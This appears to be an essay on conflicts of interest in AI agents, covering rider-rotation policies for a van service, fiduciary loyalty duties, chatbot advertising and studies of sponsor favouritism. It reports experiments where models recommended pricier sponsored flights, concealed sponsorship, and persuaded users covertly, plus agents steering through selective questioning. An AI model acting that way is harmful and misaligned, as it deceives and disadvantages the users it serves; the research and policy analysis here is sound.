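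Real tolerances are harder to find. Sundaresan and colleagues note that people are bad at quantifying their preferences, and a selfish rider could state a tolerance of zero. A cap is still worth having because it protects people from excessive individual requests, though it doesn't limit how many requests they get.

Rotation addresses the number of requests. Suppose a van needs one person to walk each day, and either of two regular passengers would do. Ruth accepts 90% of requests and Tom accepts 30%. Over a hundred days, the expected results are:

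| Policy | Ruth's walks | Tom's walks | Total walks | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask Ruth first, and Tom if she refuses | 90 | 3 | 93 | 110 |
| Alternate who is asked first, and ask the other after a refusal | 76.5 | 16.5 | 93 | 140 |
| Alternate, and ask only one person a day | 45 | 15 | 60 | 100 |

Alternating who is asked first doesn't reduce the number of walks and adds only thirty requests, so an operator has little excuse for always starting with Ruth. But she still does most of the walking. To equalise their walks, the agent would have to ask Tom three times as often as Ruth, which would punish him for refusing. It might be better to stop asking people for a few days after they have walked.

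The operator can also disclose whether the change benefits other passengers, the operator's budget or both. This helps a rider who would walk to help a patient but not to save a contractor money. Disclosure does little for a rider who cannot bring herself to refuse, so the operator should still use a cap and rotation.

### The case for a duty of loyalty

Operators may not adopt such protections voluntarily if they lead to fewer walks or sales. Lawyers and trustees can also profit at the expense of people who cannot check their work, and the law makes them fiduciaries, with a legal duty to act with loyalty and care. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries" with similar duties.

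In *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain*, Balkin argues that companies that offer free services and sell advertisers access to users have an incentive to manipulate those users. He defines manipulation as persuasion that preys on someone's emotional vulnerabilities and lack of knowledge, benefits the persuader or its allies, and makes the other person worse off. Unlike most definitions, this one depends on who gains. He denies that users have struck a fair bargain with these companies, partly because their data also reveal things about other people who haven't agreed to anything.

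Different fiduciaries owe different kinds of loyalty. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2022) distinguishes loyalty as obedience from loyalty to a person's best interests. A lawyer owes the first kind and must ultimately follow her client's wishes, even mistaken ones. A trustee for a teenage orphan owes the second, and may refuse to buy him a sports car and pay for his education instead. Richards and Hartzog prefer the best-interests standard for digital companies because users know much less than the companies do.

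In the case of the altruistic rider, an agent that only had to obey would have done nothing wrong, since she said yes. Under the best-interests standard, it should not have asked her to walk so far. But that standard also permits some paternalism, because an agent might decide that an old woman should never walk, whatever she wants. A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to obey any limits she sets and use its judgement of her interests only to ask less of her than those limits allow.

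Richards and Hartzog would impose the duty when a company invites people's trust and controls their data and what they see online, and when people trust the company and make themselves vulnerable by exposing information. The van app plausibly meets all these conditions. The duty would extend only as far as riders' exposure to the operator, which would have to choose stops and use riders' data loyally but would not have to look after their finances.

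Other writers apply the idea directly to AI. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and Surden, 2020) describes a system as loyal to the extent that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones visible and give priority to users. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that conversational agents should meet a fiduciary standard because people confide in them about their health and money. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that an agent with no interests of its own can still be disloyal, for example by writing personalised marketing based on what a user told it in confidence.

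*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes a procedure in which the designer studies the system's context, identifies the people to whom it owes loyalty (its principals), works out their best interests, and then makes the system loyal to those interests and suitably careful. For the van, identifying the principals is the hard step. The agent can hardly ask a rider to walk for someone else if she is its only principal. If every rider is a principal, it can ask her, but it must also treat them all impartially.

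### Objections to the duty

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) makes the best-known case against Balkin's proposal, using Facebook as its example. Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. As long as only advertisers pay Facebook, Khan and Pozen argue, it has little reason to put users first. They also fear that the proposal would distract lawmakers from the underlying problems of Facebook's business model and market dominance.

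Richards and Hartzog reply that fiduciary law often ranks conflicting duties. A partner in a law firm, for example, owes duties to the other partners but must sometimes put clients first. Richards and Hartzog would rank users above shareholders, and they liken the cost to shareholders to that of any other law that restricts how a company makes money. This reply answers the legal objection better than the economic one. A company with such a strong motive to evade a duty will probably try, and regulators would need access to its systems to catch it.

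Khan and Pozen also argue that Facebook is unlike a doctor or lawyer because it provides a communications network rather than expert judgement about an individual. This strong argument about social networks applies only weakly to a chatbot that advises someone on her symptoms or mortgage.

The duty is also vague. Richards and Hartzog compare it to negligence, a broad standard that courts have made more precise over time, and argue that some vagueness keeps companies from going right up to the limit of what is legal. *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) proposes adding specific rules in five areas, including influencing people. But precision can weaken the duty. The Data Care Act, a 2019 US Senate bill, would have forbidden an online service to use personal data for its own benefit and to a user's detriment, but only if the use caused foreseeable and material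 physical or financial harm, or was unexpected and highly offensive. An agent that sent a kind rider on long walks twice a day could easily comply with that rule.

For a public service, the main conflict is between users. Richards and Hartzog cite the legal scholar Andrew Gold, who suggests that a fiduciary with several beneficiaries may have to show fairness, or due regard for each of them. This would allow a city to ask riders to walk for one another's benefit, but not to keep asking the same rider because she was the easiest to persuade.

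### Advertising in chatbots

Conflicts of interest have become more pressing since OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its advertising business passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads reached 89 countries and that more than 100,000 businesses had advertised. The number of advertisers was 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

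AI companies have different policies on advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that OpenAI shows ads below answers to some users of its free and cheapest plans, labels them, and promises that they do not influence the answers. Google may place ads within its AI-written search summaries. Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of conversations with Claude and not to let advertisers influence its answers.

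Separating ads from answers deals with only half of the conflict. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what a user wants over several turns of conversation so that the system can auction and place ads. The answer may be impartial, but the company still uses what the user said to help an advertiser sell to her. Richards and Hartzog would accept this only if the ads served her interests and wishes. They write "so be it" if loyalty means the end of such advertising markets.

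OpenAI defends its advertising by saying that it helps pay for a free service with more than a billion weekly users. Many of them could not afford a subscription, so they have an interest in the ads continuing. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of the trade-off, treats a cap on advertising as reducing both annoyance to users and the money available for the quality of the cheaper plans. The paper also mentions a bill by the US senator Edward Markey that would ban chatbot advertising to minors. Keeping the service free is a good reason to allow some ads, but it does not justify letting sponsors influence the chatbot's advice.

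### Whether models favour sponsors over users

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether models favour sponsors when a company asks them to. They had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to promote certain airlines. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an otherwise similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

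In a further test, the researchers varied the commission and the user's wealth to measure how much weight each model gave to each side. They fitted this equation to its choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. A high *β* means the model responds to how much the extra cost matters to the user, and a high *γ* means it responds to how much the company earns. The term *α* is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor. A loyal adviser would have a *γ* of zero and a low *α*.

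Most models responded to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. The main problem was a high *α*, meaning that many models followed the company's suggestion by default, regardless of how much it was worth to the company. When the user could only afford the cheaper flight, models still recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average.

The models did not state false facts about the flights. But in another experiment, when the user had already asked for a particular unsponsored flight and the model brought up a sponsored alternative, it failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Instructions to serve only the customer helped with many models but backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time. An operator therefore cannot assume that an agent will put the customer first just because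 its instructions say to.

These models are now about a year old or more, and the test resembles a travel company's chatbot more than ChatGPT, where OpenAI keeps ads apart from answers. Users may also be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) largely reproduced the main result with twelve models, then added short requests users could make. The best request reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models and to zero in two from OpenAI. But users will only think to make such a request if they already suspect a problem.

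Few people suspect that an AI agent is persuading them for someone else's benefit. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
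|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Hiding the persuasion made it weaker, but it still worked much better than the search engine, and very few people noticed it.

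It is less clear that the participants were worse off. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others did. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. But the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse than the rest on average. A real sponsor may pay to promote a product because people would not otherwise choose it.

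### Agents that buy for their users

An agent that makes purchases can act on a conflict of interest before its user sees the choice, and the user may never see a cheaper product that the agent passed over. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* says they can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects. Meta offers a rival agent, Muse.

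An agent may serve its user badly even if its company takes no money from sellers, because online shops can influence the agent. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests buying agents in simulated shops that put their preferred products first, add discount badges and warn of low stock. These methods were designed for people. Unlike a person, an agent can re-sort the results without getting tired, but it still has to recognise that the default order serves the shop.

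An agent can also favour a seller through the questions it asks, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). If a sponsor's suitcase is light but expensive, the agent could ask the user how much weight matters to her, never ask about her budget, and recommend that suitcase as the best match for her answers. Everything the agent said would be true, and someone who checked only the recommendation would find nothing wrong.

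*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes dividing the work between two agents. The buyer's agent would advise her without regard to any seller's revenue, and the seller's agent would be openly commercial. The buyer would then know which agent was trying to persuade her. This only works if different companies control the two agents, or if an outsider can check that the buyer's agent takes no instructions from the seller.

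A van service could divide the work in the same way. The city's agent would propose a stop and state who would benefit. A second agent, working only for the rider, would compare the proposal with limits she had set in advance. It could turn down a 300-metre walk on a rainy evening without consulting her, which would help most if she always said yes.
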